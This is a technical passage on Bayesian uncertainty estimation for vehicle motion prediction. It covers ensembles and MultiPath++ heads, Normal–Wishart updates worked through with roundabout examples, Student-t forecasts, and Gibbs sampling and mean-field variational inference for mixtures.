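How well the uncertainty estimate tracks error also depends on the formula applied to the ensemble's members. An earlier method by Filos and colleagues measures how much the log-likelihood of a path varies between networks. On the mixed ensemble, this measure had a correlation of 0.06 with the error, compared with 0.28 for mutual information, and mutual information did better in 41 of 42 combinations of ensemble and altered scene. Even so, the correlation between total uncertainty and error fell on most kinds of altered scene, where a driver would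 need the estimate most.

### What the repeated heads of MultiPath++ do

Lu and colleagues present their predictor, the Goal-based Neural Variational Agent (GNeVA), as an answer to two earlier practices: fitting mixture parameters as single values, as MultiPath does, and using "ensemble methods to approximate the covariances", for which they cite *MultiPath++*. The description is only partly accurate.

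MultiPath++ contains a partial ensemble. A single encoder processes the road and the vehicles, and several output layers, called heads, each produce a full mixture from the encoder's output. The main configuration has five heads with 64 components each. The heads start from different random weights, and each training example updates each head with a probability of 50%, but any error in the shared encoder reaches all five. Each head outputs its components' covariances directly, as fitted values.

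The benchmarks accept only six paths, so an aggregation step reduces the 320 pooled components to six. It first picks six centres one at a time, each chosen to bring as much extra probability as possible within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. It then adjusts the six components repeatedly until they approximate the pooled mixture. Let $r_{ik}$ be the responsibility of final component $k$ for pooled component $i$, with the centre of $i$ treated as if it were an observation. The new weight is $\bar\pi_k=\sum_i\pi_i r_{ik}$, and the new covariance is

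$$\bar\Sigma_k=\frac1{\bar\pi_k}\sum_i\pi_i\,r_{ik}\Big[\Sigma_i+(\mu_i-\bar\mu_k)(\mu_i-\bar\mu_k)^{\top}\Big].$$

The second term adds the spread of the means, so disagreement between heads widens the final covariance, and Lu and colleagues are right to that extent. But the sum doesn't depend on which head each component came from. Suppose three heads place one exit at 9, 10 and 11 metres, each with a variance of 1 and equal weight. The merged variance is 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67. It is the same if one head outputs all three components because drivers really do stop at different distances. The uncertainty is epistemic in the first case and aleatoric in the second, but the output doesn't distinguish them.

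The paper describes ensembling as a way to *reduce* epistemic uncertainty, and it judges the result by accuracy. With six components per head, going from one head to five cut the end-point error at eight seconds from 2.33 to 2.18 metres. The main configuration, with 64 components per head, had an error of 2.31 metres and ranked probable paths better. The paper claims that this configuration beat the single six-component head on every metric, but its reported miss rate was 44%, compared with 41% for the single head. The paper does not test whether the merged widths give useful warning on unfamiliar roads.

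### Why ensembles remain the method to beat

Despite these gaps, ensembles have performed well against methods that are more clearly Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared theirs with dropout and with probabilistic backpropagation, which maintains an approximate posterior over the network's weights. The ensemble had the best average log-likelihood on eight of ten regression datasets, though some of the margins were within experimental error. Its root mean squared error was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten datasets, so the gain in likelihood came from better uncertainty estimates rather than better point forecasts.

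A small ensemble also achieves most of the improvement in accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The method needs few changes to existing training code, and the networks can train in parallel.

Tests on traffic prediction have mostly agreed. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied deep ensembles and dropout to a predictor for road intersections, and reported that deep ensembles improved both its robustness and its estimates of epistemic uncertainty, including on intersections from other datasets. But the five-network ensemble in the Shifts comparison recognised unfamiliar scenes barely better than guessing, and in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (Lu,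 Cui and colleagues, 2024), an ensemble's entropy fell on unseen merging and intersection scenes.

The more practical objection is that an ensemble multiplies memory and computation by $M$, and a moving car has little time to wait for a forecast. Distelzweig and colleagues mention that training one network to imitate the whole ensemble, or repeating only the last layer, might reduce this load. With only the last layer repeated, the members share nearly everything they have learned, so they also share more of their errors.

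## A prior over one component's mean and precision

A conjugate prior lets us calculate the uncertainty about a component's mean with algebra, without the repeated training that an ensemble needs. The simplest case has one component, such as a single exit of the roundabout, and a few recorded cars that all took it. With several exits, we don't know which component each car belongs to, so the exact formulas no longer apply.

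### The Normal–Wishart distribution

A Gaussian in $D$ dimensions has a mean $\mu$ and a precision matrix $\Lambda$, both unknown here. The Normal–Wishart prior describes them in two steps:

$$\Lambda\sim\mathcal W(V,\nu),\qquad \mu\mid\Lambda\sim\mathcal N\big(\eta,\,(\beta\Lambda)^{-1}\big).$$

The precision comes from a Wishart distribution, whose draws are random symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues. The lecture notes *The Multivariate Normal Distribution* explain how to make such a draw when $\nu$ is a whole number. Take $\nu$ random vectors $z_i$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $V$, and add up their outer products, $\Lambda=\sum_i z_iz_i^{\top}$. In one dimension, this is a sum of squared random numbers. The density, which also allows fractional $\nu$, is

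$$\mathcal W(\Lambda\mid V,\nu)=\frac{|\Lambda|^{(\nu-D-1)/2}}{2^{\nu D/2}\,|V|^{\nu/2}\,\Gamma_D(\nu/2)}\exp\!\left\{-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}\Lambda)\right\},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\Gamma_D$ is a generalised gamma function that makes the total equal one.

For the roundabout exit, let positions be in metres from the middle of the exit, with the first coordinate along the road and the second across it. An engineer might choose these values before seeing any cars:

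| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | Best guess for the mean | (0, 0) |
| $\beta$ | Strength of belief in that guess, in observations | 1 |
| $V$ | Scale matrix, which sets the size and shape of the precision | $I/4$ |
| $\nu$ | Degrees of freedom, the strength of belief about the precision | 4 |

The average precision is $\nu V$, which is the identity matrix $I$ here and corresponds to a scatter of about 1 metre in each direction. With $\nu V$ fixed at $I$, each diagonal entry of $\Lambda$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/\nu}$. This is 0.71 for $\nu=4$ and would be 0.14 for $\nu=100$, so a larger $\nu$ means more confidence about the spread.

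The Wishart distribution requires $\nu>D-1$. Close to that limit, it can produce components that are very wide in one direction, because their precision matrices are nearly singular. *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (Murphy, 2007) plots sample matrices in two dimensions with $\nu=2$, and they are often nearly singular.

The average covariance is

$$\mathbb E[\Lambda^{-1}]=\frac{V^{-1}}{\nu-D-1},$$

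and it exists only if $\nu>D+1$. In the example it equals $4I$, although the average precision is $I$, because a few draws with very low precision dominate the average. The condition becomes demanding in high dimensions. For a path of thirty positions, where $D=60$, the prior needs a $\nu$ above 61 before it has any finite expected covariance.

### Updating on recorded positions

Suppose $N$ cars take the exit and end at positions $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Their mean is $\bar y$ and their scatter matrix is

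$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\bar y)(y_n-\bar y)^{\top}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of these positions. For any vector $a$, $a^{\top}\Lambda a=\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda aa^{\top})$, so every exponent in the product fits into the single expression $-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda Q)$, with

$$Q=V^{-1}+\beta(\mu-\eta)(\mu-\eta)^{\top}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\mu)(y_n-\mu)^{\top}.$$

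The aim is to rewrite $Q$ so that $\mu$ appears in only one squared term, as in the prior. Deviations from $\bar y$ add up to zero, so the sum over cars simplifies to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\mu)(y_n-\mu)^{\top}=S+N(\mu-\bar y)(\mu-\bar y)^{\top}.$$

Two squares in $\mu$ remain, one centred on $\eta$ and the other on $\bar y$. Completing the square merges them:

$$\beta(\mu-\eta)(\mu-\eta)^{\top}+N(\mu-\bar y)(\mu-\bar y)^{\top}=(\beta+N)(\mu-\eta_N)(\mu-\eta_N)^{\top}+\frac{\beta N}{\beta+N}(\bar y-\eta)(\bar y-\eta)^{\top}.$$

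Matching the terms that are linear in $\mu$ fixes the new centre $\eta_N$, and the last term is what remains. Each car also contributes a factor of $|\Lambda|^{1/2}$ to the likelihood, which raises $\nu$ by one. The posterior is therefore another Normal–Wishart distribution, with parameters

$$\begin{aligned}
\beta_N&=\beta+N, &\qquad \eta_N&=\frac{\beta\eta+N\bar y}{\beta+N},\\
\nu_N&=\nu+N, & V_N^{-1}&=V^{-1}+S+\frac{\beta N}{\beta+N}(\bar y-\eta)(\bar y-\eta)^{\top}.
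\end{aligned}$$

Murphy derives the one-dimensional version in this way and states the matrix version without proof.

The updates use only $N$, $\bar y$ and $S$, so we can discard the individual positions after computing these three values. The order of the cars makes no difference, and updating on one car at a time gives the same answer as updating on all of them at once.

*Inferring a Gaussian distribution* (Minka, 1998) describes a conjugate prior as the posterior from a "virtual data set" of imagined observations. Minka uses one count for the mean and covariance together, so the comparison with imagined data is looser when $\beta$ and $\nu$ have separate values. The example prior acts like one imagined end point for the mean and four imagined deviations for the spread, whose squares add up to $V^{-1}=4I$. As with the coin's pseudo-counts, the counts of real and imagined observations add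 up, and researchers often call the total "evidence".

### Four cars at one exit

Four cars end at (1, −0.5), (1, 0.5), (3, −0.5) and (3, 0.5), so their mean is (2, 0). Along the road, each car is 1 metre from the mean, and the squared distances add up to 4. Across the road, each is half a metre from the mean, and the squared distances add up to 1. The cross-products cancel, so $S=\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$.

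The counts become $\beta_N=1+4=5$ and $\nu_N=4+4=8$. The new centre is

$$\eta_N=\frac{1\cdot(0,0)+4\cdot(2,0)}{5}=(1.6,\,0),$$

four fifths of the way from the prior guess to the observed mean. The inverse scale matrix is

$$V_N^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1\cdot4}{5}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}11.2&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

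The 11.2 along the road is the sum of 4 from the prior, 4 from the cars' scatter and 3.2 from the 2-metre gap between the prior guess and the observed mean. The gap increases the estimated noise because this prior ties uncertainty about the mean to the noise.

### The forecast for the next car

A planner needs the posterior predictive for the next car's end point, which we get by averaging over $\mu$ and $\Lambda$. The derivation is the same for prior and posterior values of $\eta$, $\beta$, $V$ and $\nu$, so these symbols can stand for either.

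Suppose first that $\Lambda$ is known. The next position $y$ differs from $\eta$ because the true mean may not be at $\eta$, which contributes a covariance of $(\beta\Lambda)^{-1}$, and because cars scatter around the true mean, which contributes $\Lambda^{-1}$. Given $\Lambda$, these deviations are independent, so their covariances add:

$$y\mid\Lambda\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\eta,\ \tfrac{\beta+1}{\beta}\Lambda^{-1}\right).$$

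*The Conjugate Prior for the Normal Distribution* gives the mnemonic that variances add when averaging over an unknown quantity and precisions add when conditioning on data. The update from $\beta\Lambda$ to $(\beta+N)\Lambda$ is an example of adding precisions.

Averaging over the Wishart distribution for $\Lambda$ then gives

$$p(y)\ \propto\ \int|\Lambda|^{(\nu-D)/2}\exp\!\left\{-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Lambda\Big[V^{-1}+\tfrac{\beta}{\beta+1}(y-\eta)(y-\eta)^{\top}\Big]\Big)\right\}d\Lambda .$$

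The integrand is a Wishart density with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom, apart from its normalising constant. The integral is therefore proportional to the determinant of the square bracket, raised to the power $-(\nu+1)/2$. The identity $|A+c\,uu^{\top}|=|A|\,(1+c\,u^{\top}A^{-1}u)$ turns that determinant into

$$p(y)\ \propto\ \left[1+\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}(y-\eta)^{\top}V(y-\eta)\right]^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

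This is a multivariate Student-t distribution. Its standard form, with $f$ degrees of freedom, centre $m$ and scale matrix $T$, is proportional to $[1+\tfrac1f(y-m)^{\top}T^{-1}(y-m)]^{-(f+D)/2}$. Matching the two expressions gives

$$f=\nu-D+1,\qquad m=\eta,\qquad T=\frac{\beta+1}{\beta(\nu-D+1)}\,V^{-1}.$$

An end point has two coordinates, so $f=\nu-1$. Lu and colleagues use this form for each component in their motion predictor.

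The scale matrix is slightly smaller than the covariance, which is $\tfrac{f}{f-2}T$ and exists only for $f>2$. Written out, the covariance has the two parts of the law of total variance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}[y]=\underbrace{\frac{V^{-1}}{\nu-D-1}}_{\text{expected noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{V^{-1}}{\beta\,(\nu-D-1)}}_{\text{uncertainty about the mean}}.$$

After the four cars, $f=7$ and the scale matrix is about $\operatorname{diag}(1.92,\,0.857)$. Multiplying by 7/5 gives a covariance of $\operatorname{diag}(2.688,\,1.2)$. Of this, $\operatorname{diag}(2.24,\,1.0)$ is expected noise and $\operatorname{diag}(0.448,\,0.2)$ is uncertainty about the mean. Before any cars, the total was $8I$, with $4I$ from each source.

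The maximum-likelihood fit to the same four cars has centre (2, 0) and covariance $S/4=\operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.25)$. Along the road, its standard deviation is 1 metre, compared with 1.64 metres for the Bayesian forecast. Across the road, the figures are 0.5 and 1.10 metres.

A sceptic might suspect that the extra width comes only from a pessimistic prior. Minka also works out the case in which the prior's weight shrinks to zero. The predictive covariance is then

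$$\frac{N+1}{N(N-D-1)}\,S,$$

which for the four cars is $\operatorname{diag}(5,\,1.25)$. This is wider still, so the example prior made the forecast narrower than the data alone would have. Four observations in two dimensions simply leave a lot undetermined. Murphy gives a different "noninformative" prior, which counts one degree of freedom fewer. With that choice, the forecast for the same cars has no finite covariance at all. When data is this scarce, even the attempt to leave the prior out involves a choice that matters.

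### Heavy tails

The Student-t forecast also has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same covariance, because it averages Gaussians with many different precisions. The narrow ones contribute most of the density near the centre but very little far away, where nearly all of it comes from the wide ones.

At large distances, the density falls as the distance to the power $-(\nu+1)$. Doubling a large distance therefore divides the density by $2^5=32$ under the prior and by $2^9=512$ after observing four cars. A Gaussian density falls by a factor of more than $10^{23}$ between 6 and 12 standard deviations from the mean.

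The difference is large even for moderately unusual drivers. Suppose the next car ends more than 8 metres beyond the middle of the exit:

| Forecast along the road | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood Gaussian | 2.0 m | 1.00 m | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Gaussian with the Bayesian covariance | 1.6 m | 1.64 m | 1 in 21,000 |
| Student-t after four cars | 1.6 m | 1.64 m | 1 in 820 |
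| Student-t from the prior alone | 0.0 m | 2.83 m | 1 in 120 |

The greater width accounts for most of the change, and the heavier tail raises the chance by a further factor of about 25. But the extra probability is spread without regard to the road's layout, so the tails extend as far backwards as forwards, and also sideways into the verge.

Minka tested the separate effects of width and tails in a simulated classification task. The two classes were Gaussian, with different means and randomly drawn covariances. Each method learned both classes from small samples and classified 50,000 new points. The exact Student-t forecast made the fewest errors, followed by a Gaussian with the same covariance, the usual unbiased covariance estimate, and finally maximum likelihood. The differences were larger when one class had twice as many training points as the other, and Minka expects them to be negligible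 for large training sets. These results support using the formulas when data are scarce. However, the true distributions were Gaussian, as the method assumes, and the test points came from the same source as the training points.

### What happens with more data, or none

If the cars keep the same mean and the same average scatter, the forecast along the road changes with their number as follows:

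| Cars | Centre | Expected noise | Uncertainty about the mean | Total variance | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 m | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.60 m | 2.24 | 0.448 | 2.69 | 7 |
| 40 | 1.95 m | 1.17 | 0.028 | 1.20 | 43 |
| 400 | 2.00 m | 1.02 | 0.003 | 1.02 | 403 |

The maximum-likelihood variance is 1 in every row except the first, where there is nothing to fit. By 400 cars, the two methods agree almost exactly and the Student-t is nearly Gaussian. The uncertainty about the mean falls fastest because the expected noise gets smaller and the count $\beta_N$ that divides it gets larger.

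With no data, all four updates return the prior's values. The forecast then has the width the engineer chose, which may be small. If the prior had $V^{-1}=0.04I$ instead of $4I$, the forecast without any cars would have a covariance of $0.08I$, or a standard deviation of 28 centimetres. That forecast would look very confident about an exit that no recorded car had used. The prior is useful as a warning only if its forecast is wide enough to cover what may happen at an unfamiliar place.

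In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) use the return to the prior to detect unfamiliar images. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and they fit a Gaussian with a conjugate prior to the lists from each known class. For a new image, they compare its density under each known class's forecast with its density under the prior's forecast, which describes a class with no examples. They weight each known class by its number of training images and the unseen class by a constant. An image that fits the prior's broad forecast better than it fits any known class's forecast is likely to be from an unseen class.

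The updates contain no description of the scene. An engineer could keep one posterior for large roundabouts, with $N=10{,}000$, and another for miniature ones, with $N=0$. The two forecasts would then differ in uncertainty, unlike the fitted network's. But a motion predictor has to handle a continuous range of scenes without such labels, so it needs a rule for how many recordings are relevant to the scene ahead.

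### The same prior under other names

Many papers state the prior on the covariance $\Sigma=\Lambda^{-1}$ and call it Normal-inverse-Wishart:

$$\Sigma\sim\mathcal{IW}(V^{-1},\nu),\qquad \mu\mid\Sigma\sim\mathcal N(\eta,\Sigma/\beta).$$

This is the same distribution in different variables, with the same updates and Student-t forecast. Lu and colleagues define their prior on precisions but later call it Normal-inverse-Wishart.

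The choice between precision and covariance does matter if we take the peak of the posterior as a point estimate. After the four cars, the most probable precision matrix is $(\nu_N-D-1)V_N$, whose inverse gives a variance of $11.2/5=2.24$ along the road. The most probable covariance matrix is $V_N^{-1}/(\nu_N+D+1)$, which gives $11.2/11\approx1.02$. These estimates come from the same posterior but differ by a factor of more than two, because changing variables stretches the density unevenly. Averages over the posterior, including the forecast, do not have this problem.

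Linderman and colleagues set the inverse-Wishart scale to $(\nu-D-1)\Sigma_0$, which makes $\Sigma_0$ the expected covariance for any $\nu$. An engineer can then choose the expected noise with $\Sigma_0$ and the strength of belief in it with $\nu$. The covariances of all classes in their model approach the same value as $\nu$ grows, while a small $\nu$ leaves each one to be estimated mainly from its own class's data. The example prior has $\Sigma_0=4I$.

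In one dimension, the prior becomes Normal–gamma when stated on the precision and Normal-inverse-gamma when stated on the variance $\sigma^2$. The Normal-inverse-gamma version usually has a shape parameter $a=\nu/2$ and a scale parameter $b=V^{-1}/2$:

$$\sigma^2\sim\mathrm{IG}(a,b),\qquad \mu\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(\eta,\sigma^2/\beta).$$

Each observation adds one half to $a$, and $b$ grows by half of what the matrix formula adds to $V^{-1}$. The forecast is a Student-t with $2a$ degrees of freedom, and its variance is

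$$\underbrace{\frac{b}{a-1}}_{\text{expected noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{b}{\beta(a-1)}}_{\text{uncertainty about the mean}}\qquad(a>1).$$

The roundabout example provides a check. Restricting the two-dimensional prior to the coordinate along the road removes one degree of freedom, so $\nu=3$, $a=1.5$ and $b=2$. Observing the four cars raises $a$ to $3.5$ and $b$ to $2+\tfrac12(4+3.2)=5.6$. The expected noise is $5.6/2.5=2.24$ and the uncertainty about the mean is $2.24/5=0.448$, as before.

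Readers who combine formulas from different sources need to check which matrix each symbol stands for. In Murphy's section on the Normal–Wishart, for example, $T$ stands for $V$ in the density but for $V^{-1}$ in the updates. Someone who used the same matrix in both would start the update from $I/4$ instead of $4I$ and get $\operatorname{diag}(7.45,\,1.25)$ instead of $\operatorname{diag}(11.2,\,5)$. Checking the units exposes the mistake, because $S$ is in square metres and $V$ is in inverse square metres, so they cannot be added.

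## Several components and the limit of exact updating

A roundabout has several exits, and recorded end points aren't labelled with the exit each driver was heading for. Updating a component requires those labels, because the update uses the count, mean and scatter of the cars that belong to it. Without them, the exact posterior still has a formula, but it is usually too long to evaluate. Lu and colleagues say conjugate priors give the posterior a closed form, which is true once the labels are known. In practice, they fit an approximate posterior.

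### The sum over assignments

A Bayesian mixture also needs a prior on its weights. The conjugate choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the coin's Beta distribution to $K$ outcomes:

$$p(\pi)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^{\alpha_0-1}.$$

The number $\alpha_0$ acts like a count of imagined cars at each exit. If we know that $N_k$ cars took exit $k$, the posterior is again a Dirichlet, with $\alpha_0+N_k$ in place of $\alpha_0$.

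Let $z_n$ be the hidden label of car $n$, and let $z$ stand for all $N$ labels together. Given $z$, the problem splits into $K$ separate Normal–Wishart updates and one Dirichlet update. Since $z$ is unknown, the posterior averages over every possible value of it:

$$p(\pi,\mu,\Lambda\mid y)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid y)\;p(\pi,\mu,\Lambda\mid y,z).$$

Lee, Marin and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions*, derive this expansion for conjugate priors in general. For Gaussian components, the weight of each assignment is also a formula:

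$$p(z\mid y)\ \propto\ \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Gamma(\alpha_0+N_k)\;\beta_k^{-D/2}\;\big|V_k^{-1}\big|^{-\nu_k/2}\;\Gamma_D(\nu_k/2),$$

where $\beta_k$, $V_k$ and $\nu_k$ are the updated parameters for the cars that $z$ puts in component $k$. Conjugacy therefore makes every term easy, but there are $K^N$ of them. Ten cars and three exits give 59,049 terms, and a hundred cars give about $5\times10^{47}$.

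Faster computers hardly help. *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (Celeux, Kamary and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1990 attempt to enumerate every split of a sample into two groups. After a week of computation, it had reached 30 observations, or about a billion splits. A machine a million times faster would handle only 20 more observations in the same time.

Some mixtures of discrete distributions avoid the explosive growth in terms because many assignments give identical updates. Lee and colleagues needed only 520 distinct terms for two components with one simulated sample of 30 counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Positions on a road are real numbers, so almost every assignment gives a different mean and scatter, and the terms don't merge.

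Four cars at a fork are few enough for an exact answer. The branches are at −2 and +2 metres from the midpoint, and each has a component with its prior centre there. Both components have $\beta=1$, $V^{-1}=4$ and $\nu=4$, and $\alpha_0=1$. The cars end at −3, −2, 0 and 2 metres, so the third could belong to either branch. Of the sixteen assignments, two hold 82% of the probability:

| Cars on the left branch | Cars on the right branch | Posterior probability | Expected centre of right branch |
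|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2 | 0, 2 | 44.5% | 1.33 m |
| −3, −2, 0 | 2 | 37.2% | 2.00 m |
| −3, −2, 0, 2 | none | 6.3% | 2.00 m |
| −3 | −2, 0, 2 | 4.2% | 0.50 m |
| Twelve other assignments | | 7.8% | |

Summing over the assignments that put the car at 0 on the right gives a probability of 0.55. Lee and colleagues remark that in any sample most of the weights are close to zero, so most of the assignments in a full enumeration barely affect the result. But it is hard to find the few that matter without computing the weights of the rest.

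### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling avoids the sum by drawing random labels and parameters in turn. Each sweep has two steps:

1. For every car, draw a label with probability proportional to $\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y_n\mid\mu_k,\Lambda_k^{-1})$, using the current parameters.
2. Treat those labels as known, and draw new weights from the updated Dirichlet and a new mean and precision for each component from its updated Normal–Wishart.

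Over many sweeps, the draws follow the exact posterior. At the fork, the sampler would assign the car at 0 to the right branch in about 55% of sweeps, and the centre of that branch would usually be lower in those sweeps than in the others. The draws therefore preserve the dependence between the car's assignment and the branch's centre.

The guarantee holds only in the long run. Celeux and colleagues describe a test on a mixture with 70% of its weight around 0 and 30% around 2.5, where the posterior has a second, much lower peak. A sampler started near that lower peak did not leave it in a realistic number of sweeps. In a similar run, the lower peak was at least 50 units below the higher one in log-probability, a factor of more than $10^{21}$. A sampler may have to relabel most of the observations at once to leave such a peak, and this becomes less likely as the dataset grows.

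### Updating with fractional counts

Mean-field variational inference replaces the random draws with an optimisation. It looks for the closest approximation $q$ to the posterior in which the labels are independent of the parameters:

$$q(z,\pi,\mu,\Lambda)=q(z)\,q(\pi,\mu,\Lambda).$$

*Inferring Parameters and Structure of Latent Variable Models by Variational Bayes* (Attias, 2013; reprint of a 1999 conference paper) shows that this assumption is enough to recover the conjugate families. The best $q(\pi,\mu,\Lambda)$ is the product of a Dirichlet and $K$ Normal–Wisharts, and $q(z)$ is a table of responsibilities $r_{nk}$. Each depends on the other, so the algorithm updates them in turn.

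Given the responsibilities, every car counts towards every component in proportion to $r_{nk}$:

$$N_k=\sum_n r_{nk},\qquad \bar y_k=\frac1{N_k}\sum_n r_{nk}\,y_n,\qquad S_k=\sum_n r_{nk}(y_n-\bar y_k)(y_n-\bar y_k)^{\top}.$$

The updates for one component then apply unchanged, with $N_k$, $\bar y_k$ and $S_k$ in place of $N$, $\bar y$ and $S$. They give each component its own $\beta_k$, $\eta_k$, $\nu_k$ and $V_k$. The Dirichlet update for the weights is $\alpha_k=\alpha_0+N_k$.

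Given those parameters, the new responsibilities come from averaging the logarithm of each component's weighted density:

$$\log r_{nk}=\mathbb E[\log\pi_k]+\tfrac12\mathbb E\big[\log|\Lambda_k|\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(y_n-\mu_k)^{\top}\Lambda_k(y_n-\mu_k)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

The constant makes each car's responsibilities total one. Because the factors are conjugate, all three averages have formulas:

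$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E[\log\pi_k]&=\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi\Big(\sum_j\alpha_j\Big),\\
\mathbb E\big[\log|\Lambda_k|\big]&=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\psi\Big(\frac{\nu_k+1-i}{2}\Big)+D\log2+\log|V_k|,\\
\mathbb E\big[(y_n-\mu_k)^{\top}\Lambda_k(y_n-\mu_k)\big]&=\frac{D}{\beta_k}+\nu_k\,(y_n-\eta_k)^{\top}V_k\,(y_n-\eta_k).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$, and $\psi(x)\approx\log x-\tfrac1{2x}$ for large $x$. The term $D/\beta_k$ lowers the responsibility of a component whose centre is still uncertain.

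### One iteration at the fork

At the start, both components have their prior parameters and differ only in their centres. The log-odds in favour of the right branch are then $\tfrac12\nu V\big[(y+2)^2-(y-2)^2\big]=4y$. For the cars at −3, −2, 0 and 2 this gives −12, −8, 0 and 8. Three cars belong almost entirely to one branch, and the car at 0 counts half towards each. The updates give:

| | Left branch | Right branch |
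|---|---|---|
| Count $N_k$ | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Weighted mean $\bar y_k$ | −2.00 | 1.33 |
| Weighted scatter $S_k$ | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| $\alpha_k$ | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| $\beta_k$ | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Centre $\eta_k$ | −2.00 | 1.60 |
| $\nu_k$ | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| $V_k^{-1}$ | 7.0 | 5.6 |

These values determine the next responsibilities. For the car at 0, the larger count on the left contributes −0.40 to the log-odds of the right branch. The centre of the right branch has moved closer, which adds 0.54, and a small difference in precision adds 0.01. The total of about 0.16 raises the car's responsibility on the right from 0.50 to 0.54.

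Each further round moves the right-hand centre closer to the car, which raises the responsibility again. The responsibility settles at about 0.81, while the exact probability is 0.55, so the approximation is overconfident.

The forecast for the next car needs no sampling. Averaging over $q$ gives a mixture of Student-t distributions, one for each component. Each has the same form as in the single-component case, and component $k$ has weight $\alpha_k/\sum_j\alpha_j$.

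### The evidence lower bound

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the quantity that both steps increase:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y,z,\pi,\mu,\Lambda)\big]-\mathbb E_q\big[\log q(z,\pi,\mu,\Lambda)\big].$$

The "evidence" in the evidence lower bound (ELBO) is $p(y)$, the probability of the data under the whole model, and is unrelated to pseudo-counts. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) shows that $\log p(y)$ equals the ELBO plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative. Since $\log p(y)$ does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

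At the fork, summing over all sixteen assignments gives $\log p(y) = -9.36$. The ELBO is −10.09 after one iteration and −10.05 when the algorithm converges, so a gap of 0.69 remains. The ELBO is nearly flat between responsibilities of 0.50 and 0.81, which is why the car's responsibility changes so slowly. In real problems, $\log p(y)$ is unknown, so the gap can't be calculated.

Rearranging the ELBO separates the fit from a penalty:

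$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y,z\mid\pi,\mu,\Lambda)\big]-\mathbb E_q\big[\log q(z)\big]}_{\text{fit}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\pi,\mu,\Lambda)\,\big\|\,p(\pi,\mu,\Lambda)\big)}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

The expected log-likelihood depends on conjugacy because it uses the same three averages as the responsibilities. The penalty also depends on conjugacy. It compares pairs of Dirichlets and pairs of Normal–Wisharts, and it has a formula because both distributions in each pair belong to the same family. The remaining term, $\mathbb E_q[\log q(z)]$, is a finite sum over responsibilities under any prior. Computing the ELBO after each round therefore takes little computation, and *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) points out that it can serve as a stopping rule. If the ELBO falls from one round to the next, there is a mistake in the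 code.

### Why surplus components empty out

If engineers start with more components than needed, the algorithm often leaves some with almost no responsibility. An empty component keeps its prior mean and precision, so the penalty for those parameters is zero. A component in use moves away from its prior and incurs a penalty. Attias shows that in large samples, each parameter adds about $\tfrac12\log N$ to this penalty. A two-dimensional component has six parameters, so with 400 cars it must improve the fit by roughly $3\log400\approx18$ to be worth keeping.

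The updates do this gradually. When a component loses cars, $\alpha_k$ falls and so does $\mathbb E[\log\pi_k]$, which lowers the component's responsibilities in the next round. A small $\alpha_0$ greatly strengthens the effect. The factor $e^{\psi(\alpha_k)}$, which multiplies an empty component's responsibilities, is 0.56 for $\alpha_0=1$ but below $10^{-43}$ for $\alpha_0=0.01$.

This is useful when the number of exits is unknown, but a rarely used exit may lose its component too. Blei and colleagues caution that comparing ELBOs to choose between models sometimes works but is not justified by theory.

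### What the approximation gets wrong

Mean-field inference usually underestimates posterior variance. Blei and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates have correlation $\rho$. The best approximation with independent coordinates has the right mean, but each variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the true one, or 19% of it when $\rho=0.9$. This happens because mean-field inference minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which penalises the approximation $q$ heavily for covering places where the posterior $p$ is near zero, but much less for missing places where $p$ is substantial.

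In a mixture, $q$ discards the correlation between labels and parameters. At the fork, the right branch is centred near 1.33 metres if the car at 0 belongs to it and near 2 metres if it does not. The exact posterior keeps both possibilities and gives the centre a standard deviation of 1.03 metres, whereas the mean-field approximation gives 0.77 metres. This underestimate is a serious fault in a method meant to reveal ignorance, because the missing variance is epistemic.

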